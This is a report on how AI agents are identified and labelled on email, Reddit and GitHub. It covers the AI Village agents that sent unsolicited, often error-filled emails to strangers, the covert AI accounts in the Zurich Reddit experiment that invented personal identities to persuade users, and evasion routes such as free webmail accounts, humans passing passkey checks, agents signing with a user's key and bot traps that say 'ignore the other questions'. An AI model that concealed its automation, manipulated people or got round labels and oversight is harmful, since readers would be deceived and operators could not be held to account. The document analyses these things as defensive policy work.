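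Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, which breaks the signature as well. If the author's domain has a "reject" policy, a subscriber's provider may refuse the message. These refusals can cause the list software to mark the subscriber's address as dead and unsubscribe them, even though they did nothing wrong.

Engineers designed ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) to fix this. Each forwarder signs a record of its own check results, which shows the last server that the message passed before the list changed it. The last server must still determine whether to trust the forwarder. According to Herr and Levine, neither ARC nor any similar method has become widely used. List operators instead replace the author's address in the From line with one at the list's own domain. The message then passes, but the label identifies the list rather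 than the author's domain.

DMARC joined the formal standards track on 20 May 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published Herr and Levine's document and two others on reporting. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), serious work on the update began shortly after ARC was completed in 2019. Among other changes, a domain owner can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as those a forger makes up. The standard also forbids receiving servers to reject a message solely because of a "reject" policy, though its authors doubt that their advice will change much. Red Sift, an email security company, describes DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM, as still in draft.

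### When authentication became a condition of delivery

For years a sender could skip authentication and still reach most people. In 2022 Gmail started requiring some form of authentication on incoming mail, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In the same post, Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders that would take effect in February 2024, and Yahoo backed them.

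Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and make sure the domain in the From line matches at least one of the two authenticated domains. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the matching rule. Marketing mail must also include a one-click way to unsubscribe.

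Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender whose 5,000 messages all reach inboxes, 0.3% is 15 complaints. A sender above 0.3% has more trouble reaching inboxes and loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. If mail fails authentication, Google may instead delay it, reject it or put it in spam.

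Google enforced its rules in stages. It planned to return temporary errors on a small portion of failing mail, then gradually begin rejecting it in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025. Yahoo was less precise about who had to comply. According to Mailgun, Yahoo's Marcel Becker advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender.

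Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a similar rule for its consumer service, Outlook.com, also set at 5,000 messages a day. Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, announced the rule in early April and changed the penalty on 29 April. Microsoft said it would reject failing mail to avoid confusion over why a message was in the junk folder, as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes rejection, but its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder first and rejection only if the problem continues.

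The rules increased authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024.

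These figures don't measure fraud, because spammers who start signing their mail also reduce the number of unauthenticated messages. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits new Gmail security features, mainly AI models that spot scams, and doesn't mention the sender rules.

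Domain owners can also easily meet the rules without protecting anyone from forgery, because both Google and Microsoft accept a DMARC policy of "none". Valimail (2026) reports that the share of domains with an enforced policy has stalled at 42%. The owner of a domain in the other 58% may authenticate its own mail correctly without instructing receiving servers to block forgers who use its name.

### Why so much unwanted mail passes

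Darktrace, a security company, found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). In 2025, 70% of more than 32 million phishing emails passed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. Cloudflare reports that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication checks.

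All three numbers come from companies that sell other defences. They may also be too high as a measure of how often fraudsters pass at the first attempt, because a mailbox provider may have rejected some forgeries before Darktrace's software could count them. The rise from 62% to 70% could even mean that DMARC works. If providers block more forgeries, messages that pass will make up a larger share of the phishing that remains.

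A pass is also common among ordinary messages. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's public data, puts the pass rate for all mail at about 89% from July to September 2026. But DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* discusses a Cloudflare report on a different sample, in which nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed, and argues that much of this was legitimate mail from badly configured senders. The two figures can't both describe email in general, so the samples must differ in some important way.

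Suppose that 1% of mail is phishing, and that 70% of phishing and 89% of other mail passes DMARC. Out of 10,000 messages, 70 phishing messages and 8,811 others pass, so phishing makes up about 0.8% of the mail that passes. Of the 1,119 messages that fail, 30 are phishing, or 2.7%. On these assumptions, a pass hardly lowers the risk of phishing, and a failure raises it, but 97% of the messages that fail are still not phishing.

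Newly bought domains account for only a small part of the phishing that passes. In 2025, 1.6 million of Darktrace's 32 million messages, or 5%, came from such domains. Darktrace's *Beyond DMARC* points to hijacked accounts as another route, because a thief who takes over an employee's mailbox can send from the employer's real domain. Cloudflare adds that attackers often use accounts at popular providers such as Google and Microsoft, and their mail passes because the provider did send it.

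A pass gives the receiving server a reliable name to keep records under. Herr and Levine write that a pass "does not carry an explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. The pass shows that the message belongs to the stream of mail the owner authorised, so a provider can judge the owner by that stream. Google's 0.3% complaint limit depends on this, because without authentication anyone could forge spam in a shop's name and push the shop over the limit.

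A domain's reputation gives an agent's operator something to lose. In the earlier inequality, S is large for a company that has used the same domain for ten years and needs its invoices to arrive. S is small for someone who bought a domain yesterday, so filters have reason to be wary of new domains. Reputation works less well at gmail.com, where more than 2.5 billion users share one domain. No other provider can block all of them over one bad account, so the recipient has to rely on Google to find and close it.

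An agent that writes a few dozen personal messages a day also stays far below the bulk threshold. Google and Microsoft designed these rules for newsletters and mass marketing, where volume reveals a bulk sender. A language model makes it easy to send a small number of messages that each look like individual letters.

### A header that says a machine sent the message

Email has a label for automation that is older than DMARC. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) defined a header line called Auto-Submitted. Its value is "auto-generated" for mail that a program initiates, such as a nightly backup report, and "auto-replied" for an automatic answer to another message. A third value, "no", explicitly marks a message as coming from a person. In 2009, Leiba and Haardt added "auto-notified" for alerts that a user's mail filter sends. An alert can include the address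 of the filter's owner, so the header has a precedent for naming an operator.

Its main practical use is to prevent loops. If two colleagues both go on holiday with automatic replies switched on, each reply triggers another until both mailboxes are full. Under Moore's rules, an automatic responder shouldn't answer a message marked with anything other than "no".

The sender's own software writes the header, and a message without it looks like one a person sent. A DKIM signature can cover the header, but it shows only that the domain signed the value, not that the value is true. The header has worked for holiday replies because a mail loop would fill the sender's own mailbox too. An agent that wants a stranger to read and answer its message gains nothing from the header and has a reason to leave it out, since a filter or a reader might treat a labelled message as less important.

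The definitions also don't fit agents well. "Auto-generated" would suit an agent that chooses a recipient and writes to them without approval. Moore's rules forbid that value on mail a person produces manually, but they were written when manual mail was easy to tell from automatic mail. None of the three original values covers a message that an agent drafted and a person approved after a quick look. And if two agents arranging a meeting both followed the loop rule strictly, neither would ever answer the other.

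### The thank-you note to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard, to thank him for decades of work. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage that gives several language models their own computers and a shared goal. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

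In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's published logs. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address in public programming records. It then opened the ordinary Gmail page, typed the address, subject and text over several sessions, and clicked Send. Google's servers would have received the message through a web session. Gmail's page has no setting for the Auto-Submitted header, so the message almost certainly lacked it.

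Yet the message accurately identified its origin. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the address was at agentvillage.org, and the message ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system. Few labels on other platforms give readers as much information. Pike was angry about getting the message at all, not about any deception, so no label could have addressed his objection.

The name in the From line also misled some people. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such mail, although the company had no part in the project. DMARC checks only the domain, which pointed to the right operator. The display name and the part before the @ pointed to the maker of the model, and most people read the name first.

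Because the operator was easy to find, complaints had an effect. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes a summary of the week, written by a language model and marked as possibly inaccurate. The summary describes hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." By 26 December the project's Adam Binksmith had told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first.

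That response was quick but late, because in November AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had already described about 300 emails that the agents tried to send to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of which contained factual errors or made-up claims. Binksmith conceded that the project should probably have changed the instructions then. Willison thought the project was worried about the wrong thing in November. He objected to agents writing to strangers without human review, even if their facts were right.

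The new rule was an instruction to the agents, not a technical block. Willison first thought the project should have switched off their email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register a free account elsewhere. Mail from that account would pass DMARC for the webmail company's domain, and nothing in the address would link it to AI Village.

### Two letters to Bruce Schneier

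In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents, but it is uncertain whether they were. When a reader suggested that people might be pretending to be agents, Schneier answered "Possibly" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and added that both emails read like AI.

The first sender signed as "Tenner" and said that it had been given a server, a little money and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. One of its rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reported that identity checks had never stopped it, because CAPTCHAs, blocks on data-centre addresses, minimum account ages and slow payments had stopped it first. It complained that there is "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". Sites refused it in the same way whether it declared itself or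 kept quiet, so the design rewarded concealment.

The complaint is right about the incentive but too broad. If a site refuses declared and silent agents alike once it notices them, declaring only raises an agent's chance of being noticed. But Wikipedia has such a channel, and X has a label for automated accounts, though neither admits every bot that asks. A site can also have good reason to refuse an agent that declares itself, because "I am an AI" doesn't tell the site's owner whom to contact when something goes wrong.

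Email was the exception in Tenner's account. Tenner said it ran its own mail server without buying a domain, and that receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. A smaller provider refused the seventh because the sending server lacked a reverse-DNS record, which links a server's numerical address to a name. Tenner said Google accepted its mail. If so, an agent with no track record and no named operator could reach people at the world's largest mailbox provider, as long as it sent only a few messages.

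The second letter shows how an intermediary can make the domain label less clear about who sent a message. The sender gave one domain as its identity but relayed the message through a provider at another, because most mail services refused its own server. According to a note at the top, Schneier could verify the sender on its website. An authentication pass for the relay would have identified the company that handled the message, but Schneier would have had to trust the note or visit the site to connect the message to the agent.

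That letter was about traps for undeclared bots. The sender said it had read the sign-up questions of 257 communities on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, and found eight (3.1%) with instructions aimed at language models. The largest of the eight told any bot to ignore the other questions and answer a sum. A person would skip that instruction, but a naive agent would follow it and reveal itself. Mail recipients could put similar traps in an automatic reply, but they'd catch only agents that follow instructions from strangers.

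One of Schneier's readers suggested another remedy, in which an agent would have to solve a CAPTCHA, pay a tiny fee or do a small amount of computing work. Dwork and Naor's 1992 paper, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, made a similar proposal for email, in which the sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. Requiring a fee or a puzzle for each message discourages mass mailing without anyone having to identify the bots. It would probably not have stopped the thank-you note to Pike, since an agent that spends several sessions on one email can also spend computing time on a puzzle.

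An email label for agents could put Chan and colleagues' agent identifier in a header, which the operator's domain could sign with DKIM, already used for mail, much as ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. The recipient would then know which domain had declared the message to be an agent's, and could complain to that domain or filter all mail declared this way. The 2026 DMARC standard doesn't provide such a label, because it covers only the authentication of domains. Even if mail providers agreed on a header for this, operators could omit it, so providers would have to give them a reason to include it, for instance by delivering declared agent mail to a separate folder instead of rejecting it.

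Telephone companies use a graded label in a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which US regulators required large carriers to adopt on their internet-based networks by mid-2021. The carrier where a call begins signs the caller's number with one of three grades. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The grades don't show whether a person or a recording is speaking. A robocaller who rents a number openly can get an A, just as the owner of northbank-alerts.example can pass DMARC, so even if a large share of robocalls were signed, that wouldn't prove that carriers were signing falsely. Calls can also lose their signatures when they cross older networks, so a missing grade is weak evidence against the caller. The signature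 is most useful after a complaint, when an investigator can ask the carrier that signed the call who the customer was.

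## Reddit: paid access, approved apps and the [App] label

Unlike email, which anyone can send from their own server, Reddit posts must go through the company's servers, so Reddit can decide which programs to admit. The site hosts more than 100,000 discussion communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Bots have posted there since 2007, and many help the moderators. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023, and in March 2026 it announced a label for the automated accounts it permits.

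### Registered apps and what they pay

As on Mastodon, a developer who wants to use the API registers an app and receives a client ID and usually a secret. A program sends both with its requests, along with a user-agent string, according to *Reddit*, an assessment of the site's API by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ. Reddit assigns the client ID, so it can count an app's requests or block the app. It also asks developers to put their username in the user-agent string, but that part is self-declared.

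The client ID is better evidence for some apps than for others. *Reddit OAuth API Documentation*, a guide from Data365, a company that sells social media data, distinguishes three kinds of app. Script apps act for the developer's own account, web apps act for other users, and installed apps run on a user's phone or computer. An installed app can't safely hold a secret, because anyone with a copy of the app can extract it. Another program could therefore send requests under the same client ID.

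In 2023 Reddit let each registered app make up to 100 requests a minute for free and priced heavier use at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) reports that the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, expected to owe about $20 million a year, which is roughly 83 billion requests at the published price. Thousands of subreddits went private in protest, and Apollo shut down.

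Reddit said that 98% of apps would keep free access as long as they made no money and stayed below the usage threshold, according to Fortune (2023). It also promised to keep moderators' tools and bots free.

These limits restrict someone copying the whole site, but they barely affect someone running an agent that argues with people. At 100 requests a minute, a program can make 144,000 requests a day. An agent that reads a few hundred threads and writes 50 comments a day needs a tiny fraction of that.

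The charges also affected people who never ran a bot. Apollo's users typed their own comments, which reached Reddit through the API. Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, followed users of Apollo and similar apps from January to November 2023 and found that 22% left Reddit permanently because of the shutdown. Reddit had restricted a channel that both people and software used, as X did when it ended free API access the same year.

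Since late 2025 Reddit has also had a Responsible Builder Policy. Developers must get approval before they use the API, and they may not hide how or why they access Reddit's data. A developer who disguises a program as an ordinary visitor to collect data breaks the policy, whatever happens to the data afterwards. So does one who gets approval for a weather bot but uses its access to build marketing profiles. Reddit's staff decide on approvals without the public discussion that Wikipedia's editors hold for each bot, so Reddit's users can't check what a developer promised.

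### What happened to the bots people recognised

Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 Reddit bots using archived posts and comments up to 2025. Reddit users have a habit of replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated accounts, and two volunteer websites tallied these replies. From these tallies, Sun and colleagues took every account with at least ten votes, which should exclude most people who were called bots as a joke or an insult.

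The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began falling in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for API access. New posts by bots rose sharply just before the changes took effect on 1 July 2023 and fell almost to zero immediately afterwards. They partly recovered, then continued to decline through 2024 and 2025.

The timing of the sudden drop suggests that the new access rules caused it. The price probably wasn't the only reason, since most apps still qualified for free access. Some developers may have given up in protest or never repaired a bot that stopped working. As part of the protest, some bots posted messages encouraging users to stop posting and voting for a while. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

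The slower decline may partly be due to how the researchers found the bots. An account needs time to collect ten votes, so newer bots are less likely to qualify. One of the two websites also operated only from 2020 to 2023, close to the peak. Sun and colleagues checked the votes on the other site and found no systematic change that would explain the decline, but newer bots may still be undercounted.

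AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, became more active while the other bots declined. It applies rules that each subreddit's moderators write, for instance to hold back posts that contain a certain link. It has written more than 600 million comments since July 2015, or about 150,000 a day. Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis because its volume would have hidden the trends among other bots. With AutoModerator included, the decline in bot comments disappears, since it is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined.

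Open automation on Reddit didn't shrink overall, but much more of it now comes from a bot that the company runs. All 18 types of bot that Sun and colleagues identified still existed in 2026, though most had fewer active accounts than at their peak.

The study can't show what happened to covert bots. An account that everyone takes for a person gets no "good bot" votes, and one that users expose may disappear before it gets ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains mainly long-lived, active and benevolent bots, and warn against concluding that automation on Reddit has decreased. Language models may also have made bots harder for voters to recognise.

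The study therefore shows how cooperative bots fared as Reddit tightened its rules. Their developers had to register, keep to limits and sometimes pay fees, all of which someone running a disguised agent through the website avoided.

### The [App] label

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced the new label on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). It applies to accounts that use automation in ways Reddit permits. In the same post, Huffman said Reddit would check whether suspicious accounts are run by humans, keep removing harmful bots, and make it easier for users to report them.

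Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label. "Developer Platform App" marks software built on Devvit, Reddit's platform for developers. "App" marks other automated accounts that their developers have registered or that Reddit has identified.

Reddit has good evidence for the first version of the label because it hosts the software. The second version relies on either of two kinds of evidence. Some developers register their bots, which is an admission that the accounts are automated. Reddit identifies other accounts by their behaviour, and those labels are only as reliable as its detection.

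PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment in an ordinary browser. Reddit's system could label that account as an app. Social Media Today quotes Huffman as saying that when readers see the label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". That would be wrong for every comment the moderator wrote. Huffman acknowledged the problem in replies to users and said Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control.

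Reddit made this problem worse by moving the label. It had previously labelled content from apps on its Developer Platform, but from 31 March 2026 it put the label on the account's profile instead. The label now covers the moderator's own writing as well as the script's, whereas a label on individual comments can mark only the script's work. Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for themselves and their software, which is sensible but depends on the developer's cooperation.

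Readers also can't tell from the word "App" whom to complain to. Registration lets Reddit contact the developer and so act on a complaint, but a user who wants an explanation may have to go through Reddit or the subreddit's moderators.

The label doesn't cover chatbot text that a person pastes in. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Reddit lets each subreddit set its own rules about such writing, while its sitewide concern is whether a person is behind the account.

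### Human checks for unlabelled accounts

When an unlabelled account behaves like a bot, for instance by posting too fast, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it. Huffman said this would be rare. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the first methods were passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit may restrict an account that doesn't pass.

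A passkey is a login credential that its owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It doesn't reveal the owner's name, which suits a site where most people use pseudonyms. But Reddit concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. A person could unlock the passkey and then let an agent continue posting, and could do this for many accounts.

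Reddit was considering stronger methods, including World ID, which uses biometrics to show that someone is a distinct person without revealing a name. This could stop one operator from vouching for 50 accounts if Reddit allowed only one account per person. It still wouldn't show who wrote each comment. Huffman described government ID as the least private option, for use only where the law requires it, and named the UK and Australia as examples.

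Some users worried about false alarms. One said she lost an Instagram account after being wrongly flagged as a bot and couldn't get it back even after sending videos of herself. Reddit planned to use informal accusations in comments as evidence that an account might be a bot. PPC Land points out that a hostile group could exploit this by accusing people with unpopular views until Reddit challenged them. Huffman's post described no specific safeguard against this.

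Reddit's measures do quite different jobs:

| Measure | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access tier | Limits and prices an app's API requests | Agents that post little or use the website |
| Builder policy | Requires approval and a truthful account of data access | Developers who never apply |
| [App] label | Shows readers that an account uses automation | Automated accounts that Reddit hasn't identified |
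| Human check | Tests whether a person is available behind a suspicious account | Agents whose operators pass the check for them |
| Removal | Takes an account off the site | Operators who open another account |

### How many accounts do the measures reach?

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users encounter them. PPC Land, which calls these bot accounts, corrected its report to say that the figure reflects a long-standing operation, not a new crackdown. In June 2026 Huffman added that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million views of spam and cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to a PPC Land (2026) report on the site's anniversary.

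According to company figures in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit's updated detection systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20% in a year. If these numbers are comparable with the account removals, Reddit removes four accounts for every spam post or comment it stops. Most of those accounts probably never post, which fits Reddit's statement that it looks for suspicious signals as soon as someone creates an account.

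Like X's counts of suspended accounts, these figures don't measure how many agents the company misses. A large number of removals could mean that detection is good or that new accounts are easy to create, and both could well be true.

Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts carry the [App] label, how many it has asked to prove they are human, or how many failed. The closest figure is in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to the Developer Platform by the end of September 2026. This isn't a count of labelled accounts, because some apps never post and Reddit can label accounts that nobody registered. To calculate the share of bots that are labelled, we would also need the number of hidden bots.

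### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-documented case of covert AI accounts on Reddit predates the label. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

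The moderators later identified 13 accounts, which had posted more than 1,700 comments. None of the comments disclosed that an AI had written them. One account claimed to be a rape victim, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had manually reviewed each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the model received only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received a profile of the poster. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes how the researchers used a separate AI to search posters' histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and political beliefs. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

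In their draft paper, the researchers reported that posters awarded deltas to 17% of comments in the first version, 18% in the second and 9% in the third. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%, so the AI comments appeared to be three to six times as persuasive. The profiles were the most intrusive part of the experiment, but they seem to have added almost nothing to the comments' persuasiveness, since the first two versions differed by only one percentage point.

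The comparison with people is weak. The human rate came from ordinary activity on the subreddit, so those commenters may have answered different posts, replied later or put in less effort. The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit the argument. Willison questioned whether the comparison was credible, because people free to make up personal stories might do better than honest ones whether or not they use AI. The results still show that unlabelled AI comments could win over some users, who believed they were arguing with a person.

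The deception came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and told the community on 26 April. The subreddit banned bots and undisclosed AI text. The researchers admitted breaking its rules on AI-generated comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable.

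Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company hadn't known about it until afterwards. He announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts, and Lee said it had already detected many of them. This may explain why 404 Media wrote of "dozens" of bots while the moderators listed 13 accounts, since Reddit could have removed some as ordinary fakes without realising they belonged to an experiment.

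The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the study gave important insights and carried minimal risks. It had formally warned the lead researcher, and its ethics commission planned stricter reviews. After the public reaction, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

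### Would Reddit catch it today?

The access tiers would not have stopped the experiment. Its 13 accounts posted 1,700 comments in about four months, or roughly one comment per account per day. That is far below any request limit and a normal pace for a person, so a check triggered by fast posting might never have started.

The Responsible Builder Policy would have required the researchers to explain their plans before using the API, and Reddit could have refused if they had answered truthfully. But they had already broken the subreddit's rules for the study, and they could have posted through the website without applying. They also had a strong reason not to register, because the [App] label would have ruined the experiment. In the earlier inequality, L, the loss from being labelled, was the value of the whole study.

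A passkey check would probably not have stopped these accounts either, even if Reddit had challenged every one. The researchers were already reviewing comments by hand, so one of them could have unlocked a passkey 13 times. The accounts are also a borderline case as agents, because a person reviewed each comment before it appeared. If the researchers had posted the comments themselves, each account would have had the "real, live human" that Reddit says it wants to find, but users would have been just as deceived.

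The experiment could have been harder to run if Reddit had checked whether the accounts belonged to different people and linked them all to the same few researchers. But Reddit lets people keep several accounts for privacy, so it would also have needed evidence that the researchers were using theirs together to deceive others.

Detecting coordinated behaviour looks more promising. Reddit seems to have removed many of the researchers' accounts at the time, and according to Hutchinson, it now uses language models to look for subtle patterns across accounts. But the surviving accounts posted for months, and nobody has tested the new system on a similar experiment.

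Moderators might notice that an account's stories contradict each other, but this became harder when Reddit later let users hide their posting history. Moderators have complained that bot farms use the feature to avoid detection. One moderator proposed that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history, to make bot farms more expensive to run. Reddit says its automated systems still work on hidden profiles, so the feature mainly hinders volunteers who check accounts by eye.

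The researchers faced consequences mainly because they identified themselves and belonged to an institution that could discipline them. A company using the same method to promote its products would have no reason to tell the moderators afterwards what it had done.

### Closing the public API

Reddit announced on 30 September 2026 that it plans to end public API access (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). It was due to stop taking new access requests on 31 October. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps that haven't registered or responded to its messages, and in March it will cut off the rest. Developers can move to the Developer Platform or negotiate a written agreement.

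Reddit changed its plan quickly. In August, a Reddit administrator had written that the company would "continue to support limited public API access". Reddit offered $1,000 to each eligible app that completed the move. The money came from a $1 million fund, which is enough for 1,000 apps, but more than 14,000 had registered.

Some moderators objected because they relied on RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts without logging in. Reddit planned to shut these feeds down on 13 November because scrapers, programs that copy content in bulk, were using them. It offered moderators, but not other users, another way to get alerts. Moderators who had written their own tools in the programming language Python also objected to having to replace them.

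Reddit is also ending AutoModerator's power to remove, filter or approve posts in new subreddits and in those that have never used it. The Next Web (2026) reports that Reddit wants to replace this function with tools such as Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Some moderators said that losing AutoModerator would lead to more bans. A language model's decisions may also be harder to predict than those of AutoModerator, where a moderator can read the rule and see why it caught a post.

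Once the public API closes, Reddit will host most permitted bots itself and can label them from its own records. This should make the [App] label more reliable for the accounts that carry it. But developers who can't or won't move to Reddit's hosting may run agents through the website instead.

Reddit gives scraping as its reason for the closure. Scraping requires many requests, so access controls are more likely to stop it than to stop an agent that posts once a day. Gach (2026), in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*, reports that the company is now planning to go further, with a version of the site that people can use only when logged in. Reddit could then suspend the account of any agent it caught reading the site, although the operator could open another.

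## GitHub: app identities, commit credits and agents in ordinary accounts

While Reddit is closing its public API, GitHub has been giving agents more ways to take part. Programmers use GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to store code and work on it together. An outsider who wants to change a project makes one or more commits (saved sets of changes) and opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept them. One pull request can carry several names, which may all differ: the account that opened it, the author of each commit, anyone credited in the commit messages, and the owner of the key that signed the commits.

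### The names on a pull request

Suppose Dana asks an agent to fix a date bug in a calendar program. The account that other people see depends on the credential the agent uses.

An agent may run as a GitHub App, GitHub's version of a registered app. When an app acts as itself, GitHub attributes the activity to the app and shows "[bot]" after the account's name. For example, the coding agent Devin opens pull requests as devin-ai-integration[bot].

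Dana can also authorise an app to act on her behalf. GitHub then attributes the app's actions to her but adds a badge with the app's icon to her picture. Any security log entry for such an action lists Dana as the actor and notes that the request was made with an app's token. GitHub's API can also name the app in the field `performed_via_github_app`, which replaced an older field, according to GitHub's *Deprecation of performed_via_integration key* (2017).

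If Dana instead gives the agent a personal access token, a secret string that lets a program act as her, other users see only Dana. The same happens if the agent works through the website in her browser. In every case the platform assigns the account name as a label, but Dana can choose which credential to give the agent.

The names on commits are much easier to change. Git, the software that records commits, takes the author's name and email address from settings that anyone can edit. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that a search for the AI author "Claude" also picked up people named Claude. Anyone writing a commit message can also type in a credit such as "Co-authored-by", which is a line of text at the end of the message.

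A signature is harder to fake. Dana can sign a commit with a private key, and GitHub marks it "Verified" if the signature matches a public key on her account. The mark shows which key signed the commit, so if an agent on Dana's laptop signs with her key, its commits get the same mark as hers.

| What readers see | Who sets it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An account marked [bot] | GitHub, from the app's credential | Who gave the app its task |
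| Dana's picture with an app badge | GitHub, from the token she granted the app | Whether she approved this particular action |
| Dana's account alone | GitHub, from her login or personal token | Whether software was involved |
| Commit author and co-author lines | Whoever makes the commit, or their software | Whether the names are true |
| "Verified" | GitHub, after checking the signature | Who or what was using the key |

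### Copilot's signed commits

GitHub's own agent leaves the fullest record. A developer gives a task to Copilot's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author. In March 2026 GitHub added a link from each commit to the full log of the agent's session (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*). In April the agent began signing its commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*).

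If one of these commits removes a password check, a maintainer can see that Copilot wrote the change and that Dana assigned the task, then open the log to find out whether she asked for that. This is much closer to the traceable record that Hu and colleagues want than an ordinary channel label is. Anyone could type the same names and a link into a commit, but the signature covers the author line and the message, so a forger would also need the agent's key. None of this shows that Dana read the code before she asked others to accept it.

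Signing also let the agent work in projects that accept only signed commits. Before April it couldn't sign, so GitHub automatically disabled it in those projects. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* describes an interim fix that let administrators exempt Copilot from the rule while keeping it for people.

Until Copilot began signing its own commits, the rule shut out an agent that openly worked under its own name but would have admitted an agent on Dana's laptop that signed with her key. Requiring signatures can keep out strangers who have no accepted key, but not software that uses a member's key. Now that Copilot signs its commits, Dana has one less reason to pass off her agent's work as her own.

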